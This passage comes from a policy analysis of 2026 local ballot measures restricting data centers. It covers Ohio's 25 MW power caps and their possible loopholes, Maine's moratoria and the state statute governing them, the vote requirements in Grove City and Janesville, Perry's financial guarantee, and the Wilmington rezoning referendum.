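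- The developer's own estimate of peak demand is the closest match to the words, but the developer has every reason to keep it low.
- The capacity in the utility contract is harder to understate. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a company that reserved 60 MW would have to pay for at least 51 MW, so it would be odd for it to tell the city that it planned to use 24 MW.
- Installed capacity, meaning what the electrical equipment could carry, can be read off the building plans. It often overstates demand, though, because data centers install spare equipment in case something fails. A site with a 24 MW load and a complete duplicate power system would have 48 MW installed.

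The contract is probably the best evidence in most cases. Installed capacity would be a poor test of the limit itself, but officials should ask what the developer intends to do with any large surplus.

The definition also requires a facility to be used mainly for "digital information services". A company that trains its own models and sells nothing from the site might claim that it provides no service there, and a cryptocurrency miner could make a similar claim. Courts may well reject both, given what voters thought they were approving, but Alhambra's list of functions, such as processing and storing data, leaves much less room for such claims.

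### On-site power

Some developers plan to generate their own electricity. Smartland Energy planned to do so near Upper Sandusky, and according to Hall, EdgeConneX's plan in Ashville combined two data centers with a natural gas plant. Such plans raise the question of whether a site's demand would count toward a limit if little of it came from the public grid.

Read literally, the cap covers power that a data center generates itself, because the definition refers to the facility's demand and does not mention the grid or a utility. But in the electricity business, "demand" and "peak load" often mean what a customer takes from a supplier. A developer could argue that a 1,000 MW campus with its own power plant has a demand of only 20 MW, the amount it draws from the grid. If that argument succeeded, the cap would block only large projects without generators, and residents could get both a large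 data center and a gas plant beside it. A court would have good reason to reject a reading that defeats the measure so completely. Adding "from any source" after "megawatts" would avoid the dispute.

State policy could give the largest data center developers another reason to build their own generation. H.B. 646, the main data center bill before the Ohio legislature in 2026, would require facilities with a monthly maximum demand of 250 MW or more to supply themselves from sources that offset what they take from the grid.

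### Splitting a project

A developer might try to stay under 25 MW by dividing a 240 MW campus into ten buildings of 24 MW. The main obstacle is the word "aggregate", which requires officials to add up the demand of a facility's parts, so a developer cannot treat each server hall or electricity meter as a separate data center. If the ten buildings share a site, an owner and a substation, most people would call them one facility, and their total demand is well above 25 MW.

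But the word "aggregate" does not define what counts as one facility. Ten companies might each own one building on its own parcel, with its own meter and utility contract, and lease all ten to the same AI developer. Each building would then count as a separate 24 MW facility, unless the city could show that the ten were really one. Ohio courts have traditionally resolved ambiguities in zoning rules in favor of the property owner. They may not treat a charter amendment passed by voters in exactly the same way, but a city would be unwise to depend on that.

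Ordinary project documents could also help a developer argue that each building on a campus is a separate facility. The City of Piqua's *Piqua I-75 Exit 78 Business and Industrial Park Presentation* (2025) lists terms that provide for payments to the schools and the city during the tax abatement period "on each data center building". Such terms exist for tax reasons and should not decide what counts as a facility under a power cap, but they show that a campus can be treated as one project for planning and as many buildings for tax purposes.

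A stronger measure would add together the electricity demand of all buildings that have the same owner or are under the same control, sit on adjoining land, or share a substation or main tenant. Using all of these tests would cover arrangements that a single test might miss. The main tenant test matters most for AI because one operator has to run an entire large training cluster, regardless of who owns the buildings.

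Splitting a project into smaller buildings also becomes less practical as the project grows. A 48 MW project needs only two 24 MW buildings, which might look genuinely separate, but Meta's Piqua project would need 59. A developer is unlikely to invest billions of dollars on the chance that a court will treat 59 neighboring buildings with one user as unrelated facilities. The loophole is more useful for projects of perhaps 50 to 100 MW.

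### Growth after opening

An owner could also open a small site lawfully, expand it past the limit later, and argue that replacing servers is not construction. The statewide definition makes this harder because a 20 MW facility is not a data center under the text. Enlarging its electrical and cooling systems to reach 30 MW would therefore modify an existing building to house a data center for the first time, which the proposal expressly forbids.

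An owner can still get around the limit by installing the larger systems at the start. Once a building has 50 MW of wiring and cooling, the owner can fill empty cabinets over several years without modifying the building. The city could object that the owner had always planned a 50 MW data center, but it would need evidence of the plan. It therefore has a practical reason to look closely at unexplained spare capacity before issuing a permit.

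The City of Findlay, Ohio's *Proposed Data Center Zoning Ordinance* would generally require an amendment to a site's original approval for a significant increase in electrical demand, even if the building stays the same size. It treats increases in water use, sewer use and equipment the same way. The ordinance would therefore regulate how a site operates over time, unlike the 25 MW text, which covers what someone may build.

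### Who checks

Enforcement would ordinarily begin with the building permit, which city staff can refuse if the plans or the utility contract show more than 25 MW. After the site opens, staff need data on its electricity use, which they may not have. For example, under the terms the City of Piqua presented in November 2025, the city would supply power during construction, but AES would supply it once the data center was running, so the city would have no meter of its own to read.

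A city can check a data center's peak demand by making its permit conditional on access to the utility contract and regular reports of that demand, including power generated on the site. The city also needs a penalty for exceeding the limit. A rule against construction clearly lets officials stop a building, but it may not let them order an operating data center to switch off 5 MW of servers. An explicit limit on the demand of operating data centers, with a fine for each day they exceed it, would be easier to enforce.

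A state bill, S.B. 381, would separately require a data center above the bill's threshold to get approval from the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio before connecting to the grid. The bill had not advanced past a Senate committee when Essman described it in June. It would not enforce a city's cap, but an application would put the project's expected demand on record.

The large AI projects that prompted the caps could not realistically use these gaps to avoid them. The developer of a 250 MW training site needs a utility contract, a substation and usually state permits, all of which would reveal the size of the project. Lenders would also be reluctant to finance a project whose legality depends on an untested definition. The caps are less certain to apply to projects near the limit, at 25 to 50 MW, where a developer might plausibly call two buildings separate or predict a lower peak.

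### Why choose a size limit

A cap spares small commercial data centers, and it also fits the usual complaints better than an outright ban does. Demand on the grid, heat and the need for backup generators all tend to rise with the power a site draws, but a ban applies equally to a 2 MW building and a 1,400 MW campus.

Electricity demand is an imperfect measure of a data center's local effects. Two sites with the same demand can use very different amounts of water, depending on their cooling systems, and a badly placed 10 MW facility may disturb its neighbors more than a larger one on an isolated industrial site. Limits on noise and water use address those problems more directly.

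A 25 MW limit is large for the towns that adopted it. The organizers compare it to the electricity use of roughly 25,000 homes, the radio station WOWO reported. Piqua has about 20,000 people and far fewer homes, so a single data center just under the limit could use more electricity than all the city's households combined.

The limit also applies to each facility rather than to the city as a whole. Five unrelated companies could each build a 24 MW data center, for a total of 120 MW, without evading the rule. A city worried mainly about its local grid would also need a limit on total demand, or a lower threshold for each site. Voters elsewhere chose lower thresholds. Emporia, Kansas, set its threshold at 10 MW, and Grove City requires a public vote above 20 MW.

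## Moratoria

A moratorium ends on a set date, unlike a power cap, which stays in force until repealed. The three moratoria that Ballotpedia counted on 3 November were in the Maine towns of Peru, Wells and Wiscasset. Montminy lists one other Maine community, North Berwick, which approved a permanent ban.

At least seven Maine towns approved 180-day pauses that day, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, so the count of three is too low. Bethel may be one of the towns missing from the national lists. The Bangor Daily News reported that Bethel's select board had put a temporary ban on the November ballot, but Montminy's tracker omits the town. The national total of 41 measures is therefore a minimum.

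### What Wiscasset's moratorium stops

Wiscasset, a coastal town of about 4,000 people, approved its moratorium by 1,363 votes to 712, or 66%, according to the Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026). The draft described in Wiscasset Newspaper's *Wiscasset selectman suggests town vote on temp ban on data centers* suspends "the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications related to data center development". It does not halt construction under permits the town has already issued. If the pause began on the day of the vote, it runs until 2 May 2027.

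The newspaper's account mentions no retroactive clause. Such a clause can matter because a new ordinance in Maine generally does not affect pending applications, which are those the reviewing board has given at least one substantive review. A town can explicitly override that rule, as the Town of Starks did in a moratorium on battery storage that applies retroactively to applications filed on or after 1 January 2026.

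Bangor may have backdated its data center pause too. *Maine Moratoria* (2026), an online tracker, reports that the city enacted a 180-day moratorium on 13 April 2026 that repeals itself by 9 August, 118 days later. A 180-day period ending on 9 August would have begun on 10 February, so the council probably wanted to cover applications that arrived while it was deliberating. In New York, the Town of Enfield's *Draft Enfield Data Center Moratorium Law* (2026) goes further by covering every pending application and preventing developers from claiming approval by default when a board misses a deadline.

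Wiscasset had less need for such a clause because it had already dropped its best-known project. 404 Media reported that the town abandoned the proposed $5 billion data center after residents learned that officials had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer. According to The Daily Yonder (2026), local officials voted on 4 November 2025 to pause discussion of data centers. That pause covered two town-owned properties, and the new moratorium extends it to the whole town.

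The moratoria in Peru and Wells may cover different buildings, since local thresholds vary widely. Brunswick's pause, adopted in June, applies to new or expanded data centers of 1 MW or more, the Portland Press Herald reported. Hollis votes on 8 December on a pause for those with at least 2,500 square feet of data center area. McCauley notes that this area includes access roads and parking lots, so the parking for a small office could reach the threshold by itself. The Hollis board originally proposed 25,000 square feet.

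### Maine's moratorium statute

These measures bind local officials, unlike Bloomington's advisory vote for a pause, but must comply with section 4356 of Title 30-A of Maine's statutes. The Maine Legislature's *Moratoria* sets out this law, which applies to any municipal moratorium on processing or issuing development permits or licenses.

The town must need the moratorium for one of two reasons:

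- to prevent a shortage or overburden of public facilities, either during the moratorium or as a reasonably foreseeable result of proposed or anticipated development; or
- because its existing plans and rules are inadequate to prevent serious public harm from development in the affected area.

Wiscasset's draft moratorium gives two reasons: the town's ordinances were not written with data centers in mind, and data centers could burden the electric grid, water supply and wastewater system. Bangor relied on the inadequacy of its rules.

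That second ground is easier to use for a town where no developer has proposed a data center. Gorham's council adopted a moratorium 7–0, though one councilor told the Portland Press Herald that no data centers were planned there. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Dover-Foxcroft considered a pause despite the low odds of a project. Such a town may struggle to show serious public harm, and *Understanding Moratoriums* (2023), a guide from the Maine law firm Rudman Winchell, advises supporting the findings with facts and evidence. But a weak finding may never be challenged, because a company with no plans to build has little reason to sue. Once a developer appears, the town can cite a real project to support its findings.

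A moratorium can last no more than 180 days. The town may extend it for further 180-day periods if it finds that the original problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress toward solving it. The statute does not limit the number of extensions. Where a town meeting is the legislative body, the select board can extend the moratorium after notice and a hearing, without another popular vote.

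The text of Maine's moratorium law that the legislature published in October 2025 shows no amendment since 2021, and Wiscasset's 2026 draft repeats the law's conditions for extending a moratorium. Other states allow longer moratoria. In September 2026, voters in Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a 12-month moratorium by 1,335 to 143, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). A Maine town would need two 180-day terms, with new findings for the second, to cover almost the same period.

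### The statewide proposal

Many of Maine's local moratoria followed the failure of a statewide one. On 14 April 2026, the legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped new data centers of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would have barred state agencies and municipalities from approving them and created a council to recommend future rules, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026).

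Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, largely to protect a project in the town of Jay. A majority of the House voted on 29 April to override the veto but fell short of the required two-thirds, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Maine Legislature sustains Mills’ data center moratorium veto* (2026). The bill had originally passed the House by 79 votes to 62, also less than two-thirds. The Jay project fell through weeks later anyway, and some of its supporters blamed political resistance.

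Towns then began to act on their own, often with stricter thresholds than the state's. In Maine Morning Star's *Local Maine officials look to pause data center development* (2026), Brunswick councilor Richard Ellis called the local measures "kind of a stopgap" until the legislature could return to the issue. The next attempt has better prospects because Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said she would sign a ban and Democrats will have larger majorities in the new legislature.

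### What six months costs a developer

How much a pause costs a developer depends mostly on when it begins. Suppose a developer pays for a 15-month option on a site, which is the right to buy it at an agreed price within that time, and needs 30 months from then to get a 100 MW data center running. The developer plans to spend six months on surveys and talks with the utility, six on the town's review, three on building permits and 15 on construction. The schedule is illustrative, and a grid connection of that size can take much longer.

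| When a six-month pause begins | What it stops | When the data center opens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, during surveys | Filing an application, for one month | Month 31 | The town writes rules that exclude the project |
| Month 7, during the town's review | The remaining review | Month 36 | The option expires six months before the permits arrive |
| Month 13, while permits are pending | The remaining permits | Month 36 | The same |
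| Month 16, during construction | Nothing that already has a permit | Month 30 | Later buildings on the campus need new permits |

The month 7 and month 13 cases assume the moratorium covers pending applications. If it does not, the developer may lose no time.

An early pause does little harm to a developer because most of the work at that stage does not need the town's permission. The developer can still survey the land, design the building and negotiate with the utility. It may even benefit from seeing the new rules before committing to a design.

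In the middle two cases, the option expires in month 15, but the permits don't arrive until month 21. The landowner may agree to extend the option for a fee, or may prefer another buyer. The developer could also buy the land before getting the permits, but would then own a site where the town might soon ban data centers.

Delay also postpones income. At an assumed rent of $150 per kilowatt a month, a fully leased 100 MW data center would earn $15 million a month, so a six-month delay would defer $90 million. The developer loses much more if its tenant leaves, and an AI company that needs computing power by a certain date may rent it elsewhere.

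A short moratorium can cause a much longer delay if a developer loses its place in line for a grid connection. Utilities often handle large requests in order and may require developers to show that they control a site and are meeting deadlines. A developer whose option on a site expires during the moratorium could lose its place. If a new request takes 18 months to reach the same point, a six-month moratorium will have delayed the project by at least 18 months, which may be enough to end it.

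The developer also cannot know at the start whether the pause will last only six months. One extension would delay the opening in the middle two cases to month 42, and lenders may not want to wait to learn whether the pause will be extended.

### What followed earlier moratoria

Moratoria spread quickly in Maine during 2026. The *Maine Moratoria* tracker had identified only Bangor's by April. The Maine Monitor's *Here are the Maine towns weighing data center bans* reported that at least 21 municipalities had adopted data center moratoria or similar ordinances by 28 October. The eight towns that voted in November bring the total to at least 29, far below Ohio's 125.

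These figures count adoptions and do not show how many pauses ended, were renewed or became permanent. Many of the pauses are also too recent to judge. For example, the 180-day pauses that Brunswick and Scarborough adopted in June were not due to finish their first terms until around the start of December.

The fate of individual projects is more informative, although moratoria can get too much credit for stopping them. Wiscasset's $5 billion project and the one in Nottingham had fallen through before voters approved moratoria. The governor vetoed the statewide moratorium to save the project in Jay, but it later collapsed anyway. Public opposition seems to have mattered more in these places than any moratorium.

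Other moratoria affected projects that had already been proposed. Sanford's council imposed a 91-day emergency pause in May that stopped a 1,000-acre proposal along the Mousam River, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Sanford imposes emergency data center moratorium, halting Mousam River project* (2026). Scarborough's council passed a pause after residents raised concerns about a developer's plan for a 52-acre lot, the Bangor Daily News reported. In Eastport, a proposed underwater data center went on hold after the city passed a ban. These projects could still go ahead, but the pauses gave opponents a chance to shape the rules.

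### How long a pause is likely to last

A moratorium is the easiest binding restriction for a developer to outlast because it expires without repeal and a town can end it early. Walztoni (2026) reported in *Bucksport approves temporary data center ban* that Bucksport may lift its pause in less than six months if it updates its regulations. Wiscasset's town manager, Dennis Simmons, told the select board that the proposal was "not about saying 'never' to data centers". The requirement of reasonable progress also makes it risky for a Maine town to keep renewing a pause while doing nothing, and developers elsewhere have challenged moratoria on due-process grounds.

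Ed Polewarczyk, who opposed the Wiscasset moratorium, argued that a data center would greatly reduce property taxes and that companies would take the measure to mean "We don't want you", according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board gets thanks for eying data center temp ban*. If he is right, some of the effect will outlast the 180-day pause, because a company that has chosen another town is unlikely to return.

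A moratorium can also lead to permanent restrictions. Moscow, a Maine town of about 500 people, adopted a moratorium on solar farms, then a very restrictive ordinance and finally a ban on commercial projects. Wiscasset has already moved from a pause on two properties to one covering the whole town. But North Berwick skipped a moratorium because officials thought that a November vote on permanent rules could produce a ban sooner, according to *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium* (Oss, 2026). About 78% of voters approved the ban.

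Wiscasset will probably need an extension even if it works steadily. Its staff and planning board must draft new rules, take them through board meetings and put them to a town meeting. The moratorium, a much simpler text, took 11 weeks from the select board's first scheduled discussion to the vote. If the permanent rules took as long to reach a vote, the town would have only about 100 days to write them. If the moratorium expired before the new rules passed, a developer could apply under the old ones.

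A non-emergency statewide ban passed in Maine's 2027 session would start in about mid-September, more than four months after the first term of Wiscasset's moratorium ends. The session is due to end in June, and state laws normally take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, unless two-thirds of both chambers pass them as emergency measures. A single extension would cover the gap by keeping the town's moratorium in place until 29 October 2027, three days before the vetoed state moratorium would have ended.

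## Later votes, impact standards and financial guarantees

Some measures keep data centers legal but require a project to win a public vote, pass a technical review or provide a financial guarantee before it can go ahead. Unlike a moratorium, these conditions have no end date, and unlike a ban, they can be met without changing the law. On 3 November, voters in Grove City, Janesville and Perry approved such conditions, while voters in Harwood rejected one.

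### Grove City

Issue 28, the vote requirement in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, was meant to thwart data centers, according to *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments* (Geniusz, 2026). Headwaters, a developer, wants to build a campus of at least six server warehouses, Geniusz (2026) reported before the election in *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent large developments*.

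The campaign explained the rules in The Grove Guys' *Special Bonus*, a podcast episode recorded while volunteers were still collecting signatures. A project meets the first test if it covers at least 50 acres, draws at least 20 MW, or uses at least 500,000 gallons of water a day. The city's law director must then decide whether it is heavy industrial development, and it needs a vote only if it is. A 60-acre housing subdivision, for example, would meet the first test but would not need a vote, because the law director would not classify it as heavy industrial development. Residents have 30 days to appeal if they think the law director has wrongly cleared a project, and the city council makes the final decision.

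A developer that wants to avoid a vote will probably argue that its data center isn't "heavy industrial", because other places have treated data centers as light industry. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that Harwood rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial for its data center. The rezoning that Wilmington's voters rejected was also to light industrial, according to Ballotpedia. Unless the amendment's own definition settles this, the council could decide that a data center needs no vote, though that would be politically risky for its members so soon after Issue 28 passed.

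Opponents argued that the amendment could also harm growth unrelated to data centers. The organizers' comparison suggests that the thresholds spare most ordinary projects. By their figures, the local Mount Carmel hospital covers about 37 acres, uses about 40,000 gallons of water a day and can draw at most 4.4 MW, so it falls below all three thresholds. The organizers expect the Headwaters site to cover 310 acres and draw 250 to 300 MW. The opponents' concern is more realistic for a large factory, which could pass both tests.

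If a project needs a vote, the applicant must hold public education sessions and pay to put the question on the next primary or general election ballot. The vote takes place before the city's normal review, so a developer that wins still needs zoning approval and permits.

The amendment also sets impact standards for a project after it opens. The approved levels of electricity and water use become limits, and the operator must report its use every quarter. If use rises 10% above the approved level, the project must go through the approval process again, including another vote. In the campaign's example, a site approved for 25 MW would need a new vote at 27.5 MW. A developer could avoid a second vote by requesting more power than it needs at the start, though a larger request might lose it votes. Ohio's 25 MW caps have no clear equivalent rule for an owner who gradually adds servers to a building.

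The campaign's draft also included a decommissioning fund to clear the site if the owner leaves, and fines to be split equally between the city and the surrounding area. The surrounding area matters because Grove City was due to annex the site from Pleasant Township. The two organizers on the podcast live outside the city, so they could not sign their own petition. Under their draft, the city would have to seek a joint election with the township, but the host conceded that if this fails, township residents' votes may not count equally.

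### Janesville and Port Washington

Janesville's initiative covers a single property, the city-owned site of a former General Motors plant and the neighboring JATCO land. The city needs voters' approval before it may lease, sell, transfer or approve development of the undeveloped part of the site if total project costs exceed $450 million. Any one of these four acts requires a vote, so a sale needs one even if nobody has applied for a permit. Both the location and cost conditions must be met, so a $2 billion data center elsewhere in Janesville would not need a vote under this rule, nor would a $400 million factory on the GM site.

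The proposal behind the petition was far above the $450 million threshold. Viridian Partners planned an 800 MW campus with 11 buildings for about $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News' *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). At that price of $10 million per megawatt, the threshold would correspond to roughly 45 MW. But Viridian's figure seems to cover only buildings and electrical equipment. If the threshold also counts AI servers, and they add another $25 million per megawatt (a rough assumption), it would correspond to about 13 MW.

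Bond measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, show how much a project's total can depend on whether equipment is counted. McCauley reports that voters there considered up to $5 billion in bonds for a project's land acquisition and up to $50 billion for its equipment and improvements. These amounts are ceilings rather than budgets, but a developer and its opponents could reach very different totals for the same campus. Janesville should say whether a tenant's servers count toward its threshold before anyone relies on it.

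Approval requires a majority vote at a general or special election. According to Ballotpedia News, if voters reject a project, any new development plan or agreement for the site needs another referendum. Read literally, this rule would apply even to a small warehouse proposed after a failed data center vote. The drafters more likely meant only new plans above $450 million, but a cautious buyer would want the city to confirm that.

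The petition qualified with 3,927 certified signatures, 12 more than required. The measure then won 62.82% of the vote in unofficial results, although Viridian's proposal was already dead (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Business groups objected that the site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. They have a point, because the projects that need voters' consent are the ones best able to pay for it. The cleanup would add less than 7% to the cost of a $450 million project but 30% to a $100 million one.

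Voters in Port Washington, a Wisconsin city where Oracle is building a $15 billion data center campus, had adopted a different kind of vote requirement in April, by 2,710 to 1,371. It applies to tax incremental districts, in which a city uses the growth in property tax revenue from new development to pay for roads, pipes and other project costs. The city needs voters' approval for a district if its projected base value is at least $10 million or its projected costs are above $10 million.

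The Port Washington rule restricts one way of paying for a project, so a developer that can cover the costs itself needs no vote, however large the data center. The rule therefore constrains a rich technology company much less than a housing developer with thin margins, which supports business groups' complaint that such measures may obstruct housing and factories. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other groups sued the city to block the measure.

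### Perry's financial guarantee

Perry's initiative requires hyperscale developers to provide a financial guarantee if they seek certain tax incentives. It does not require a vote or limit a project's size, so it would impose no requirements on a 1,000 MW campus whose developer seeks none of those incentives.

A financial guarantee makes someone other than the project company responsible if the company breaks a promise. It could be a bank's letter of credit, an insurer's bond or a commitment from a wealthy parent company. Developers often put each data center in a separate company with few other assets, so a village with only that company's promise might recover very little if the company fails.

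It is unclear whether Perry's guarantee must secure promised payments, the cost of removing an abandoned building, or both. The amount matters just as much, because a $1 million bond would cover little of the expense if the village had to spend $30 million to clear a half-finished campus.

Most developers would probably accept the duty if the incentive were generous. Suppose a tax break saves a project $15 million a year and a bank charges 1.5% a year for a letter of credit. A $100 million guarantee would cost $1.5 million a year, a tenth of the saving. The developer would be more likely to forgo the incentive if it had to deposit cash. At an 8% cost of capital, depositing $100 million would cost $8 million a year, more than half the saving.

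Grove City's decommissioning fund is harder to avoid because the requirement applies whether or not a company gets a tax break. It is the better design for a village worried about abandonment. Perry's makes more sense if the main worry is giving public money to a company that fails to deliver what it promised.

### Why Harwood voted differently

Harwood's proposed charter amendment would have required an independent professional review of the technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a large industrial development. The city would also have had to make more information public. The amendment would not have banned anything or required a public vote on each project. Voters rejected it 325 to 105.

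Applied Digital was already building a data center. The project became public in August 2025, and the city council approved it the next month. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the company in July (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Residents angry about the speed of the approval formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and drafted the amendment. Michael Swartz, a member of the group, said the amendment would not have affected the two existing buildings, which total 280 MW (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

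Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure, saying that its requirements would burden a small city financially and could affect other businesses. The regional chamber of commerce joined a coalition of residents to pay for mailers against the measure. Swartz blamed the mailers and a rewritten ballot summary that he said made the proposal sound more burdensome.

How much any of this changed the result is guesswork. The explanations come from people who campaigned on the question and have an interest in how the result is explained. For the measure to pass, 111 of the 325 opponents, about a third, would have had to switch sides. A misleading summary could have persuaded that many, but that would be a large effect. Organized opposition alone cannot explain the result, since Janesville's measure won easily despite business opposition and billboards urging a no vote.

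The cost argument may have mattered more in Harwood, which has fewer than 1,000 people and would struggle to pay for outside engineers. Residents may also have seen little point in new rules once construction had begun. Voters in Clarksville likewise supported bonds for a data center already under construction. But Port Washington's voters restricted incentives by a wide margin while Oracle's campus was under construction there, so construction does not reliably make voters more supportive of data centers.

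### A 200 MW project under each rule

The example below is a hypothetical 200 MW data center on 120 acres that uses 300,000 gallons of water a day. At Viridian's cost per megawatt, it would cost $2 billion, excluding servers. The times are estimates and assume no lawsuit.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Added steps | Added time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove City | Yes, on acreage and power, if the city finds it heavy industrial | Finding, possible appeal, public sessions and a vote; quarterly reports after opening | 5 to 11 months | Losing the vote; needing another at 220 MW |
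| Janesville | Yes, on the former GM site only | Vote before a lease, sale, transfer or approval | About 3 months with a special election | Losing the vote and needing another for any new plan |
| Port Washington | Only if it needs a tax district above either $10 million trigger | Vote on the district | About 3 months or more | Losing public money for infrastructure |
| Perry | Only if the developer seeks the listed incentives | Arranging the guarantee | Little, if done during incentive talks | Cost of the guarantee |
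| Harwood, had it passed | Probably | Independent review, disclosure, hearing and written findings | 3 to 6 months | An unfavorable review or a dispute over the evidence |

The range for Grove City includes a month for the law director's finding, a month for appeals and three to nine months to reach a ballot. The time to reach a ballot varies because Ohio's filing deadline for local questions is normally about 90 days before an election. A developer that narrowly misses the February deadline for a May primary has to wait until November.

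Some of this time can overlap with work that a developer must do anyway. If surveys and utility talks take six months, as in the moratorium schedule above, a developer that starts the Grove City process on the first day would lose no more than five months. Headwaters faces a longer wait because, shortly before the podcast, the city council voted six to one for a separate 12-month moratorium. That moratorium probably lasts until around mid-2027, so the first realistic date for a vote is November 2027 if the city won't start the process sooner.

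The Harwood review would have been the easiest of the binding tests for a well-prepared developer. An independent engineer might confirm the developer's noise and water estimates, which would give officials a record to support their approval. A vote is less predictable because a developer can lose even after meeting every technical standard.

### Is a required vote a ban in effect?

Grove City's organizers said "there's no ban here". They argued on The Grove Guys that residents will approve a project if it is good enough, and that the company will then arrive as an invited guest. After Janesville's vote, the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce argued that a required referendum adds uncertainty that can send investment elsewhere. A developer that can choose a town with no such rule may never ask for a vote, and the requirement then works like a ban even though nobody has rejected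 the project.

The year's results mostly support the business group's prediction. By mid-November, voters had favored restrictions in 46 of 47 contests. In an August advisory vote, 87% of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, opposed data centers, although the village had only held preliminary talks with a developer. Many of these contests were about general rules, though, so they are weak evidence of how residents would judge a particular offer. Wilmington's lopsided vote against rezoning is a closer comparison because it concerned one project.

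Some evidence also suggests that better terms are not enough to win approval. DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion data center although its developer had offered wider-ranging community investments and protections than any developer had before, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). The village's refusal is weaker evidence than a referendum on the same offer would be. Ashville's voters rejected a resolution that set out terms for negotiating with EdgeConneX, which suggests that some residents object to the project itself and would not accept it on any realistic terms.

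The best evidence on the other side is Clarksville's vote on 1 December to approve up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Residents had forced the vote by petition after the city council approved the financing in July. The two ordinances also authorized agreements for payments in lieu of taxes, which gave voters a financial reason to approve them. The result shows that a data center company can win a local vote in 2026, but construction had begun months earlier and the vote concerned only the financing, so it does not show that residents would have invited the project in.

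A developer's decision to try also depends on how much it must spend before the vote, so Grove City's early vote is better for developers than a late one would be. Suppose a developer spends $4 million on land options, studies and a campaign, and approval would make the site worth $80 million more. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 5%. If the vote came only after $20 million of design work and utility deposits, the chance would have to exceed 25%. Developers may believe they have a 5% chance in some towns, but few could count on 25% given the 2026 results.

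Voters can lift a ban in a city charter by amending the charter, so a ban is legally closer to a required vote than the names suggest. In practice, a developer in Grove City can ask residents to accept one project with known limits on power and water, while a developer in Edgewater would have to persuade them to repeal a general prohibition, which could open the city to every other data center company.

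The Grove City and Janesville rules are likely to work much like bans on large AI data centers while public opinion remains this hostile. If opinion softened, one successful vote could clear a project without any change to the law. By contrast, a developer with enough money can proceed under Perry's guarantee or Port Washington's tax-district rule without winning a vote.

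## Rezoning votes and advisory questions

In Wilmington, Ohio, and Boulder City, Nevada, voters restricted data centers by voting no. A "no" vote keeps the law as it is, so its effect depends on what the law already allows. The land in Wilmington was zoned residential, so a data center could be built there only if the zoning changed. In Harwood, where a data center had already been approved under the existing process, a "no" vote favored the industry.

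### How a rezoning referendum works

A zoning map assigns each parcel of land to a zone, and the zoning code lists what owners may build in that zone. A city council rezones a parcel by passing an ordinance that moves it to a different zone. Courts usually treat this as making law, so residents can often force a vote on it.

Under Ohio's general law for cities, a rezoning ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after it reaches the mayor. A valid petition filed within those 30 days suspends the ordinance until a majority of voters approve it. If voters reject it, the parcel keeps its old zoning. The vote does not change the zoning code, so data centers remain lawful wherever the code already allowed them.

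A council can also repeal the ordinance before the vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents who considered the city's data center ordinance too weak submitted 700 signatures against it. The council repealed it by 4 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Ballotpedia quotes the mayor, Russell Whipple, as saying "we can turn around and re-enact it at the next meeting". Waiting for the election would have left the ordinance suspended for five months. Suspending a rezoning helps its opponents because the land keeps its existing zoning, but Mason's ordinance contained the city's rules for data centers, so suspending it could have left the city with weaker protection than the ordinance gave.

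Many petitions fail before they reach a ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of an annexation and rezoning gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a similar number of signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the properties. But opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of 838 acres and had 21,029.

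### Wilmington

The Wilmington council had rezoned four rural residential parcels as light industrial to make room for a $6 billion data center. The data centers planned for Janesville and for Joliet, Illinois, would cost $10 million to $11 million per megawatt. At that rate, $6 billion would pay for roughly 540 to 600 MW, well within the range of a large AI data center.

Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development filed 1,529 signatures on 20 March 2026. The group needed 1,122, which Ballotpedia gives as 35% of turnout in the last election for governor. Trenton, an Ohio city of about the same size, required only 128 signatures for its charter amendment. Residents of an Ohio city with a charter may therefore find it much easier to propose a permanent limit on every data center than to overturn a single rezoning.

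The petition suspended the project for the 228 days between its filing and the election, which is longer than a 180-day moratorium in Maine would have delayed it. Voters then rejected all four rezonings, each by roughly 80%, and the parcels remain rural residential.

After voters reject a rezoning, an Ohio council can probably pass it again, because the state's general referendum law does not appear to set a waiting period. California makes a council wait a year before passing the same ordinance. The developer could also submit a new application, perhaps for a smaller site or with stricter conditions, unless the city's own code requires a wait. In either case, residents could petition against the new ordinance.

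They would probably need more signatures next time, because the requirement is based on turnout in the most recent election for governor. That is now November's election, when turnout across Ohio was a record. The earlier requirement of 1,122 signatures implies that about 3,200 people voted in Wilmington in the previous election for governor. If more than about 4,400 voted there in November, even all 1,529 signatures from March would be too few.

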